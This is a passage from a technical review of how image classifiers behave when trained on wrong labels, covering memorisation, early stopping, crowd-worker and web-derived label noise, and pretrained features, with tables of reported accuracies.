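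In Liu and Lu (2026), *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, large batches even appear to favour wrong labels. Liu and Lu trained networks on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, using the whole training set as one batch. Early in training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest this is because the same wrong labels affect every update in full-batch training, while small batches keep changing which wrong labels are present.

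They report a similar pattern on MNIST, but that evidence is weak. After one full-batch step with 5% noise, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network with the same accuracy that had learned nothing from the wrong labels would match about 10.8% of them, because its predictions would be wrong for 97.1% of images and a random wrong label matches a wrong prediction one time in nine. After the second step, the network matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones.

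In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained a ResNet to distinguish cats from dogs using CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of which were automobiles with fixed random labels. They varied the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and either kept the peak learning rate the same or raised it in proportion to the batch size. In every case, the network fitted all the random labels and its accuracy on new images of cats and dogs stayed close to its best level.

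Batch size therefore did not determine whether accuracy collapsed in this test. But the automobiles did not change the labels on cats and dogs, much like the white noise in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tried random labels on cats and dogs and got broadly similar results, but they did not vary the batch size there. Neither experiment tested leads nearly as small as those for which Rolnick and colleagues proposed their explanation.

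### Labels that change at every step

Some researchers add label noise on purpose to prevent overfitting. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with correct labels and flip a new, small random share of them at each training step. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" in one step and "dog" again in the next, so the network has no fixed wrong label to memorise.

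They prove that fresh label flips during training can help when images contain a weak class signal and a lot of irrelevant detail. In their simplified two-class model, ordinary training fits the irrelevant detail and has a test error of at least 24%. With the flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error becomes very small. They also trained a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with added image noise, and flipping labels helped more as the images became noisier.

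On average, flipping labels in this way is the same as training on softened labels, so it leads to the same kind of loss as the infinite-batch calculation. Huang and colleagues point out that the training process can still differ because the flips are random. Their results don't imply that errors already in a dataset are harmless, because repeated passes average the labels differently:

| Type of noise | Labels for one image | Average label over many passes |
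|---|---|---|
| Replacement | one, the same in every pass | that label, even if it is wrong |
| Dilution with reused images, α = 100 | the same 101 in every pass | the proportions among those 101 |
| Fresh noise at each step | a new random draw each time | the expected proportions, with the correct label ahead |

In their main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues therefore used label noise that falls between ordinary dataset errors and fresh noise. They did not vary the batch size in their check with new images, and larger batches might help less when each image has a single, fixed label.

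## What happens when a network fits the wrong labels

A large network can learn every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, when each image has one fixed label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this by shuffling training labels at random. The networks reached high or even perfect accuracy on the shuffled labels, according to *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026). Completely random labels have no connection to the images, so a network that has learned them can only guess on new images.

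Fitting all the training labels is called interpolation. Since networks can interpolate even random labels, limited capacity can't explain why they often cope well with noise. How well they cope depends partly on how long they train and how each memorised label affects predictions for new images.

### Correct labels come first

Ketha and Ramaswamy followed seven combinations of network and dataset through training, from multilayer perceptrons on MNIST to an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Some replacements were correct by chance, so with ten classes, between 18% and 72% of the labels were wrong. They trained each network until it matched at least 99% of its training labels or had made 500 passes over the training data. Test accuracy rose early in training, then declined as the networks fitted more of the wrong labels.

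In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) study a network with one hidden layer, trained on tightly clustered data with a limited fraction of wrong labels. They prove that in the first steps of training, while the weights are still near their starting values, the network fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. To fit the wrong labels, the weights have to move much further, which takes many more steps.

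Suppose a cluster contains 100 nearly identical pictures of dogs, 70 labelled "dog" and 30 labelled "cat". A small change to the weights affects the predictions for all 100 pictures in much the same way, so the 70 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones. The network can fit the wrong labels only by reacting strongly to tiny differences between the pictures, which requires a large change to the weights.

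The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, and real photographs are less neatly clustered than the data it assumes. It also requires the correct label to be the most common one in each cluster. If an annotator labels every poodle "cat" and the poodles form their own cluster, the network will learn the wrong label in the early steps of training.

### Copying the label frequencies

An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, shows most clearly what happens after the early phase. They grouped CIFAR-10's classes into two, animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. Cats are a tenth of the images, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They then trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more filters in each layer, until it matched every training label.

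The network classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects. Other animals were largely unaffected, even though the labels never distinguished cats from dogs or frogs. The network had evidently learned to recognise cats as a separate group and mislabelled them about as often as they were mislabelled in the training data.

Of the cats in the training set, 70% had the correct label, "animal", and 30% had the label "object", so a classifier that always chose the most common label would have got every cat right. The network chose "animal" for about 70% of cats and "object" for about 30%, more like a random draw from the labels. Copying the label frequencies is also worse at predicting new noisy labels, matching only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²), while always answering "animal" would match 70%.

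In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal used all ten classes and gave a varying share of the training airplanes the label "automobile". As that share increased, the share of test airplanes that the network classified as automobiles rose steadily and stayed close to it. A classifier that picks the most common label would instead switch abruptly from "airplane" to "automobile" when the share of mislabelled training airplanes passed 50%.

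The accuracy of a network that copies frequencies therefore depends on the noise rate, and the margin has no effect on it. The table compares the two ways of predicting, assuming that every image has a definite class and the network makes no other mistakes:

| Noise in the affected classes | Margin, in points | Choosing the most common label | Copying the label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, one wrong class | 40 | 100% | 70% |
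| 50%, split 30/20 between two wrong classes | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 45% pair flips | 10 | 100% | 55% |
| 70% uniform, ten classes | 22 | 100% | 30% |
| 60% pair flips | −20 | 0% | 40% |

When Nakkiran and Bansal tested the 30/20 split on CIFAR-10, the network's errors on test images closely followed the transition matrix. The 55% for pair flips is close to the final MNIST accuracy that Han and colleagues measured. The last row is past the tipping point, where copying the frequencies works better because it sometimes produces the correct label.

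### Which errors a network can copy

The network can confine its errors to cats only if it can tell cats from other animals. The pattern disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal used a multilayer perceptron, which confuses cats with dogs even when trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. It also disappeared when they stopped training the ResNet early. This agrees with the medical imaging studies, in which biased labels harmed a group of patients mainly when the network could recognise that group.

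They turn this into a conjecture. Divide the images into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and suppose that the same kind of network, trained on the same number of images labelled by group, would identify the group of a new image with an error rate of at most *e*. The conjecture is that, for an interpolating network,

(group, prediction) on test images ≈ (group, label) in the data

where the two distributions differ by at most *e* in total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

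For small groups this is a loose limit. Cats labelled "object" make up 3% of the data, so if *e* is 5%, cats that the network calls objects could make up from 0 to 8% of the test set. The match in the experiment was much closer than the conjecture requires. Nakkiran and Bansal acknowledge that they can't say exactly which datasets and classifiers the conjecture applies to.

They prove the conjecture, with a small extra allowance, for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. If the classifier can identify cats, the closest image to a test cat is nearly always another cat. The proof also assumes that picking the training image closest to a random test image is roughly like picking a training image at random. The closest image is then a typical cat, with a 30% chance of the label "object". The proof doesn't work for a vote among many neighbours, because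 a vote picks the most common label.

A vote among networks helps for the same reason. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of interpolating networks came much closer than single networks to choosing the most common label. If 11 networks each have an independent 70% chance of being right about a cat, their majority is right 92% of the time. With 45% pair flips, the same vote would be right only 63% of the time, so when the margin is small, a reliable vote requires many more networks. Real networks trained on the same noisy labels also make some of the same mistakes, although in some of the experiments different random starting weights helped about as much as separate training sets.

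### Partial memorisation can be enough

A network can reproduce label noise in its predictions without fitting every training label. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 for 200 passes. With 70% uniform noise, the network matched only 58% of its training labels, yet its predictions on new images followed the noise transition matrix, which implies an accuracy of about 30%.

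Only 30% of the training labels were correct, so at least 28 of the 58 points of training accuracy came from wrong labels, which means the network had memorised at least two fifths of the wrong labels. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute the low training accuracy to data augmentation, which changes each image slightly each time the network sees it. The network has to fit a wrong label to many versions of the same image, which makes the label harder to memorise.

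They also derive how often such a network will match new noisy labels. For an image of true class *i*, the network predicts class *j* with probability *T*ᵢⱼ, and the noisy label is *j* with the same probability. If the two are independent, they match with probability Σ *T*ᵢⱼ², summed over all the classes *j*. For ten classes this gives:

- uniform noise: (1 − ε)² + ε²/9
- pair flips: (1 − ε)² + ε²

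Someone who knows the type of noise can measure the match rate and solve for ε. Otherwise, the match rate is ambiguous. A rate of about 50% could come from 30% uniform noise, with a margin of 67 points, or from 45% pair flips, with a margin of 10 points.

The same formula shows why uniform noise is easier to clean up than pair flips. Suppose we train a network on half the data and keep only those images in the other half whose labels match its predictions. With 50% uniform noise, the label and prediction agree on the correct class for 25% of images and on a wrong class for 2.8%, so selection reduces the noise rate from 50% to about 10%. With 40% pair flips, those figures are 36% and 16%, so the noise rate falls only from 40% to 31%.

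In practice, Chen, Liao and colleagues used a smaller ResNet, stopped after 50 passes and repeated the selection four times. With 50% uniform noise, this recovered about 90% of the correctly labelled images, and about 10% of the selected labels were wrong. Shorter training limits memorisation, so each round of selection did better than the formula predicts.

### How the amount of data changes the outcome

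In their later work, Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes for a network trained until its accuracy on the training labels stops improving:

| Amount of data | Training labels matched | Predictions on new images | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to learn the classes | nearly all | unreliable and different in each run | low |
| Enough to learn the classes, but the network can fit every label | nearly all | follow the transition matrix | about 1 − ε |
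| Too much for the network to fit all the wrong labels | about 1 − ε | mostly the correct class | nearly 100% |

High training accuracy on noisy labels is a bad sign, as the second and third rows show. A network that matches all its noisy training labels misclassifies a fraction ε of new images, while one that can match only a fraction 1 − ε of its training labels classifies new images correctly.

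Chen and colleagues observed all three outcomes in their experiment with points in a plane, but they concede that deep networks may not have enough data to reach the third. Nakkiran and Bansal don't expect an interpolating network to approach the best possible classifier if the network grows along with the dataset, so more data removes the problem only if the network eventually becomes unable to fit it all.

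This helps to explain the dilution experiments of Rolnick and colleagues. Their reused images carried conflicting labels, which no network can match completely, so the second outcome was impossible. In datasets with one label per image, only limited capacity or limited training can prevent it.

Data augmentation may move a network some way towards the third outcome. Chen and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise for 200 passes. Without augmentation, the final accuracy was 60.9%, close to 1 − ε. Random flips and crops raised it to 70.1%, and stronger distortions such as rotations and colour changes raised it to 74.2%. Augmentation also helps networks trained on clean labels, so reduced memorisation may not account for the whole gain. The final 74.2% is still far below the 90.1% that the network with strong augmentation reached earlier in the same kind of training.

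### When fitting the noise does little harm

Theorists have also found cases where a model fits every wrong label and still predicts almost as well as possible. This is called benign overfitting, after *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020). Chatterji and Long (2020) prove a similar result for two-class linear classifiers in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. The result requires far more dimensions than training examples and a limited share of wrong labels.

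A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each image consists of a class signal and its own random detail, a direction in a space of *d* dimensions. A linear classifier can memorise an image's wrong label by adding a weight along that image's detail. When *d* is large, random directions are nearly at right angles, so the added weight has only about 1/√*d* as much effect on a new image as on the memorised one. If the classifier memorises *m* wrong labels, their effects on a new image partly cancel, and the total is about √(*m*/*d*) on the same scale.

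With 2,500 wrong labels and 10,000 dimensions, the combined effect of the wrong labels on a new image is about half as strong as the effect of one memorised label on its own image. With a million dimensions, it's a twentieth as strong. If the class signal is stronger than this combined effect, the classifier gets most new images right despite having memorised all the errors.

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier is at the opposite extreme. Each training image determines the prediction for the region around it, and a mislabelled image has as large a region as a correctly labelled one. A fraction ε of new images will therefore fall nearest to a mislabelled one, however much data there is. The networks of Nakkiran and Bansal behaved much more like this classifier than like the linear model.

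Benign overfitting also depends on the memorised details being unrelated to one another. If the wrong labels are concentrated on poodles, the mislabelled images have features in common, so their effects add up on any new image of a poodle instead of cancelling out. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect overfitting to be harmless when the errors are concentrated on a recognisable kind of image.

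### What survives in the hidden layers

Even when a network's predictions get worse, its hidden layers may still separate the classes. To measure this, Ketha and Ramaswamy used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a hidden layer's output. One of their probes groups the training images by their given labels, including the mislabelled ones, and finds the main directions in which each group's hidden-layer outputs vary. It then assigns a test image to the label whose directions best fit that image's hidden-layer output.

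Early in training, this probe's accuracy mostly rose with the network's own. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and settled higher. A simpler probe with one direction per class often did even better, especially with more noise.

The researchers then replaced the trained weights in the network's final layer with these single directions. In most cases, this improved the accuracy of a network that had memorised its labels, without further training or clean labels. The main exception was the ResNet, where the replacement reduced accuracy at lower noise rates.

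However, the probes also scored well above chance on untrained networks with random weights. At high noise rates, probes on the first layers of the untrained ResNet were more accurate than the trained network ever became. Some of the information must therefore come from the images themselves rather than from training.

How a probe uses the labels also matters. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried logistic regression, which learns to predict the noisy labels from the hidden-layer outputs. In most cases, its accuracy on at least one or two layers declined along with the network's. They suggest that logistic regression loses accuracy because it is trained to predict the wrong labels, whereas the other probes only summarise all the images with a given label. Under uniform noise, the mislabelled images in each group come from every other class, so they have little influence on the group's main direction.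 Under pair flips, they would all come from one other class. The experiments used only uniformly random labels, so they don't show whether the repair would work with pair flips.

### Stopping with a noisy validation set

A simpler remedy is to stop before the network has memorised the errors. To find the right moment, one can hold out some of the noisy data and keep the version of the network that matches the most held-out labels. Chen and colleagues did this with 5,000 of CIFAR's 50,000 training images. They then used the chosen network to relabel the training data and trained a second network on the new labels. These are the accuracies for ordinary cross-entropy training with strong augmentation:

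| Dataset | Noise | After the last pass | Version chosen by noisy labels | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% uniform | 74.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% uniform | 59.2% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% class-biased, five classes affected | 79.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% uniform | 56.0% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% pair flips | 51.1% | 54.5% | 55.6% |

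Stopping early recovered most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only three points under pair flips on CIFAR-100. Selection with a validation set is limited to the versions of the network that training produces, so improving it won't help much if none of them is very accurate.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for held-out labels applies to one classifier chosen in advance, and picking the best of many versions makes it more likely that the match rate is overestimated. With 5,000 labels and 99% confidence, the overestimate could be 2.1 points for one classifier and about 3.1 points for the best of 200. This overestimate is divided by the margin, so with a 10-point margin, 3.1 points could hide an error rate of 31% on correct labels.

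*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* compares early stopping with noisy and clean validation sets on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions. Training stopped after ten passes without improvement. In 93% of the settings, accuracy with noisy validation labels was at least as high as with clean ones, or lower by no more than the variation between runs. On MNIST with 72% uniform noise, ordinary cross-entropy training reached 88.4% accuracy with noisy validation labels, 88.3% with clean ones, and 34.2% without early stopping.

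Early stopping can give worse results if it ends training too soon. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-biased noise, training to the end gave better results than early stopping for all six losses, whether the validation labels were noisy or clean. The rule stopped training after ten passes without improvement, which was probably too few. According to the paper, at low noise rates of around 5%, accuracy can also fall and then rise to a second peak that is higher than the first.

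### When noisy labels choose the wrong classifier

For uniform noise, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proves that noisy and clean validation labels always rank classifiers in the same order, given enough of them. The two error rates are related by

error on noisy labels = ε + margin × error on correct labels

so a classifier with fewer true errors also has fewer apparent ones, as long as the margin is positive. The paper also proves that no other type of noise guarantees the same ranking for every dataset and every set of classifiers.

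The guarantee fails because some mistakes match the noisy labels more often than others. Suppose dogs are labelled "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 35% and "fish" 5%. One classifier gets 60% of dogs right and classifies the rest as cats, so it matches 50% of the noisy labels. Another gets 75% right and classifies the rest as fish, so it matches only 46%. The less accurate classifier scores higher on the noisy labels because its mistakes agree with a common labelling error.

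The paper gives an example with decision trees, which classify data through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The trees were trained on 2,000 artificial points in three classes, with about 42% pair flips. The tree depth that was most accurate on noisy labels was 18% less accurate on correct labels than the best depth for those labels. But when a small neural network was trained on the same data, its accuracies on noisy labels and on correct labels peaked almost together.

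Chen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't contradict this failure, because it assumes that one of the available classifiers gets everything right, and the decision trees may all have been well short of perfect. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* calculates how much accuracy a wrong choice can cost under pair flips if the classes don't overlap:

loss of accuracy ≤ ε × shortfall / [(1 − 2ε)(1 − ε)]

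The shortfall is how far the chosen classifier's match rate is below 1 − ε. At 42% noise, each point of shortfall allows a loss of about 4.5 points, so the chosen tree could lose 18 points if it matches 54% of the noisy labels instead of the ideal 58%. If there is no shortfall, no loss is possible, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

Chance may also have contributed. If a tree misclassifies an extra 18% of the points and always gives the flipped label, its match rate with the noisy labels falls by only 2.9 percentage points. With 400 held-out points, the difference between the two trees' match rates would typically vary by about two percentage points, so the worse tree could sometimes match more of the noisy labels.

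The bound doesn't explain why networks do so well, since they are rarely perfect either. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* suggests that each type of mistake they make is rarest at about the same point in training. The paper tests this on three MNIST digits, each with 55% correct labels, 30% of one wrong label and 15% of the other. Mistakes towards one wrong label were rarest after five passes through the data and mistakes towards the other after six, and both then became more common. If every type of mistake is rarest after the same pass, accuracy on noisy labels must peak at the same time as accuracy on correct labels, whatever the mix of wrong labels. This shared timing was observed on the datasets tested and could fail to appear elsewhere.

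Every version of this method also needs the correct label to be the most common one. In an MNIST test where the tipping point was 33% noise, the results from noisy and clean validation sets were nearly identical below that rate and diverged immediately above it.

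## Evidence from human annotators and web data

In the two main controlled studies, human labelling errors did more damage than synthetic noise, and wrong labels from the web did less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of synthetic noise for comparison, and the web study also changed the images.

### Relabelling CIFAR with crowd workers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The official labels serve as the true ones. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and the researchers built several sets of labels from the answers, together called CIFAR-10N:

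- Random 1, 2 and 3 each use one worker's label per image, and 17% to 18% of the labels are wrong.
- Aggregate uses the majority vote, and 9.0% are wrong.
- Worst uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2% are wrong.

Each image in CIFAR-100N has a label from one worker, who first chose a group of related classes and then a class within it. The class is wrong for 40.2% of images, and the group is wrong for 25.6%.

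These rates depend heavily on the working conditions. CIFAR-10N paid workers three cents to label ten images within two minutes, plus a bonus if they completed many such tasks. The earlier CIFAR-10H project set no time limit and removed people who did badly on easy images, and only about 5% of its labels are wrong. Within CIFAR-10N, the average noise rate of single labels ranged from 13% in one batch of 5,000 images to 25% in another. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted careless answers in the noisier batch.

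The transition matrices look like a mixture of uniform and class-biased noise. Each class has one or a few common wrong labels, and the other wrong labels are rare and roughly equally likely. In CIFAR-10N, workers confused trucks and automobiles most, about 25% to 30% of the time, and mistook animals mainly for other animals. They also favoured "automobile" over "truck" and "horse" over "deer".

In CIFAR-100N, annotators confuse most classes mainly with three or fewer others. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, a wrong label is more common than the correct one, although only 40% of labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

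Some of these errors are debatable. The official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", and a worker who answers "man" counts as wrong. CIFAR's creators searched the web for each class name and had students remove the images that didn't fit, so the official label is the search term, which may not describe the most prominent thing in the picture. The 40.2% therefore overstates how often workers misidentified what they saw.

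### Whether human errors depend on the image

If the errors depended only on the class, every kind of truck would have the same proportions of wrong labels. To test this, Wei and colleagues split each class into five clusters of similar images, using the features of a network trained on correct labels. They then compared the human labels with synthetic ones generated from the same transition matrix. In every CIFAR-10 class except automobiles, the proportions of human labels within clusters differed from the synthetic ones by more than chance would explain. In CIFAR-100, only about half the classes differed in this way.

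The reported p-value for CIFAR-10 is about 10⁻³⁶, but it probably overstates the certainty. The researchers measured the same images ten times with small random alterations, so the measurements are not independent. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The workers' errors are somewhat concentrated on particular images. All three labels are correct for 59.8% of images, compared with the 55.8% expected if each worker's errors were unrelated to the image. Differences between the ten batches explain only about 0.3 percentage points of this gap, although differences between classes could explain more. The concentration is much weaker than in the synthetic experiments that relabelled whole clusters. All three workers gave the same wrong label to only about 240 of the 50,000 images.

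### Human errors compared with synthetic ones

Wei and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet for 100 passes on the human labels and on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. Trained on the official labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. The last column shows results for Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other.

| Labels | Noise rate | Synthetic errors, ordinary training | Human errors, ordinary training | Human errors, Co-teaching |
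|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 9.0% | 92.1% | 87.8% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 17.2% | 91.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 40.2% | 86.7% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% | 60.4% |

On CIFAR-10, training on a single worker's labels lowered accuracy by about eight points, four times as much as synthetic errors with the same matrix did. Since the matrix is the same, the difference must come from which images have the wrong labels. This fits the earlier finding that errors do more harm when similar images share them. Wei and colleagues also found that networks became highly confident about more of the training images when trained on human labels than on synthetic ones, and attribute this to workers mislabelling misleading images.

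The Worst labels exaggerate the problem. Suppose 70% of workers would label a picture of a dog correctly and 30% would label it "cat". One worker's label is then correct 70% of the time, and the majority vote of three workers 78% of the time. But the Worst label is correct only if all three workers are correct, which happens 34% of the time. Choosing the worst of three labels therefore makes a wrong label the most likely one once 21% of workers make the same mistake, even though most people recognise the image. Nobody would collect labels this way, so the Random and Aggregate sets are better evidence about real annotation.

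The gap on CIFAR-100 was about one point, within the variation between runs. The errors there depended less on the image, and in a few classes a wrong label was the most common one under both kinds of noise. Those wrong majorities may have mattered more than how the errors were spread within each class.

Co-teaching recovered much of the lost accuracy in all four cases, but it did worse than ordinary training on the degraded-image benchmark of Islam and colleagues. Human errors on CIFAR therefore seem less concentrated than the errors in that benchmark, even though they are more harmful than purely class-biased errors.

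### Replacing images with wrong ones from the web

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied labels from image searches. A "ladybug" class built from search results, for example, will also contain pictures of flies. The researchers searched Google Images for the classes in Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Three to five people then checked whether each result matched its label.

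They then replaced between 5% and 80% of the original images in each class with wrong search results and kept the labels as they were. For comparison, they added uniform noise to the original images at the same rates. The table shows the best and final accuracy of an ordinary network trained from scratch.

| Dataset | Noise rate | Uniform, best | Uniform, final | Web, best | Web, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
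| Mini-ImageNet | 0 | 73.1% | 72.8% | 70.9% | 68.5% |
| | 40% | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| | 80% | 25.9% | 14.0% | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 0 | 90.5% | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| | 40% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| | 80% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% |

Web noise lowered accuracy far less than the other kind. At 80% noise on Stanford Cars, the network reached 43% accuracy with web noise and 3% with the other. Both kinds leave only about eight correctly labelled images per class, so the number of correct labels can't explain the difference.

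Accuracy also fell less after its peak under web noise, and on Stanford Cars it hardly fell at all, so stopping training early helped little. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the correct labels first when the noise comes from the web. A simpler possibility is that networks memorise the mislabelled web images, but this does little harm to their predictions on the test images.

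### Why images from outside the label set may do less harm

Suppose 80% of the images labelled "ladybug" show flies and other insects that have no class of their own. Every ladybug in the training set can still have the correct label, as the CIFAR-10 photographs did in the white-noise experiment. Under 80% uniform noise, by contrast, four out of five ladybugs are labelled as some other class.

Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, that wrong search results resemble the correct images. A fly has legs and wings, so a picture of one may help a network learn features useful for recognising ladybugs. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations. Doing so would require wrong images that also come from outside the label set but look nothing like the class.

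The measured damage is low partly because the test set contains only images from the listed classes. A network that labels every fly a ladybug therefore loses no accuracy, though that error could be serious in an app for identifying insects.

The annotators who checked the search results judged only whether each label was correct, and did not name the true class when it was wrong. The share of wrong images that belonged to another listed class is therefore unknown, as are the transition matrix and the margin. If most of the wrong images had come from one other listed class, the damage could have been much greater.

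The correctly labelled images came from the original datasets and the mislabelled ones from the web, so a network might have told them apart by style. To check this, Jiang and colleagues built a version in which the correctly labelled images also came from the web. Accuracy again varied much less across the ten noise levels than under uniform noise, so a difference in style is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller variation.

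Web noise was less harmful but harder to remedy. MentorMix, Jiang and colleagues' method of favouring low-loss examples and blending them with others, raised the average best accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 58.3% to 70.9% under uniform noise, but only from 64.9% to 67.0% under web noise. This makes sense if web noise does harm mainly by removing correct images. Uniform noise leaves those images in the dataset with the wrong labels, and a good method can still use them.

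### Large web collections with unknown true labels

Most datasets with natural label noise lack correct labels for the training images. Clothing1M has about a million pictures from shopping sites, sorted into 14 classes using the sellers' descriptions. Wei and colleagues list its noise rate as 38%, estimated from a small part of the data that has verified labels. Jiang and colleagues trained with MentorMix on only the noisy labels and reached 74.3% accuracy.

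That is better than the 62% one would expect from a network that copied the label frequencies, so the network probably did more than reproduce the noise. But it is impossible to tell how many of the remaining errors come from wrong labels, because some classes of clothing may look alike and nobody has trained the same network on the same million images with correct labels.

Clothing1M is still useful for comparing methods. Chen and colleagues report that choosing a network by its accuracy on noisy validation labels improved several methods on this dataset too. Their proof that such labels are reliable assumes that errors depend only on the class, which is unlikely to be exactly true of sellers' mistakes.

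Results on WebVision show how differences between images can be mistaken for an effect of label noise. WebVision contains 2.4 million web images collected by searching for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Jiang and colleagues trained a network on it in the ordinary way and got 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, almost 19 points below the 80.3% for the same architecture trained on ImageNet. The WebVision-trained network got 70.9% on WebVision's own validation images, which cover the same classes, so at least part of the 19-point gap probably comes from differences between the two datasets' images.

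JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million automatically labelled web images, is an extreme case. Researchers can test whether the labels in such a collection are useful by training a network on them and evaluating it on a well-labelled benchmark. They can also check whether a larger sample works better. But a larger sample contains more correct labels as well as more wrong ones, so an improvement doesn't show that the wrong ones are harmless. Measuring how much the wrong labels reduce accuracy would require correct labels for a large sample of the same images.

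Random errors in test labels mostly lower every network's score by a similar amount. But if the people who labelled the test images made the same mistakes as those who labelled the training images, a network that had learned those mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. CIFAR-10N largely avoids this problem because its test labels come from the original dataset, not from the crowd workers.

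### Pretrained features and human errors

Zhu and colleagues tested their recommendation to learn features without the noisy labels. They passed the CIFAR images through DINOv2, the network trained on unlabelled images, without changing its weights. They trained only a linear classifier on its output, treating the human labels as correct. The table compares this approach with the ResNet-34 of Wei and colleagues and with ProMix, the strongest of four specialised methods.

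| Labels | ResNet-34, ordinary training | ProMix | Linear classifier on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 85.0% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 77.7% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 55.5% | 73.8% | 83.2% |

The simple classifier did best everywhere except on the Worst labels. But DINOv2 had learned from a huge number of other images, so the comparison doesn't show that ignoring the noise is better than handling it.

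Other experiments in the same paper help to separate the causes of this robustness. A linear classifier on raw pixels lost little accuracy as uniform noise increased, but it was inaccurate even with clean labels. Zhu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 images without labels and put a linear classifier on its features. This classifier was much more accurate than the one on raw pixels, and its accuracy also barely fell as the noise increased. The ResNet-50 had seen no outside images, so the robustness doesn't require outside knowledge. Features that wrong labels can't affect, combined with a classifier too simple to memorise those labels, are enough.

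Zhu and colleagues use the same DINOv2 features to estimate that relative signal strength is zero for at most 4% of images under the Worst labels. A wrong label would therefore be the most probable one for only a small share of images, despite a noise rate of 40%. They call this a conjecture. They estimated the label probabilities with linear classifiers, which smooth over small groups of images, so they could have missed groups where a wrong label is the most probable one.

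Pretraining protects much less when all the network's weights are then trained on noisy labels. Jiang and colleagues trained all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained network on Mini-ImageNet with 80% uniform noise. Accuracy peaked at 76.1% and ended at 19.7%, almost exactly the share of correct labels. The peak is weak evidence about learning from noisy labels, because the network had already learned these 100 classes from ImageNet's own labels. On Stanford Cars, whose classes are much finer than ImageNet's, the peak at the same noise rate was only 16.1%. Stanford Cars also has far fewer images per class, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

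### Adapting vision-language models with noisy labels

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, can classify images from the class names alone. Its accuracy before any training on the noisy labels is therefore a natural baseline. Anything above it was learned from those labels, and anything below it is damage. The averages that Li and colleagues report for prompt training conceal large differences between datasets:

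| Dataset | CLIP before prompt training | Ordinary, 40% uniform | Ordinary, 40% pair flips | Modified loss, 40% pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.9% | 93.1% | 69.8% | 92.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 24.4% | 34.7% | 29.7% | 33.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 65.3% | 71.6% | 49.5% | 75.2% |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 81.4% | 91.1% | 63.2% | 93.7% |

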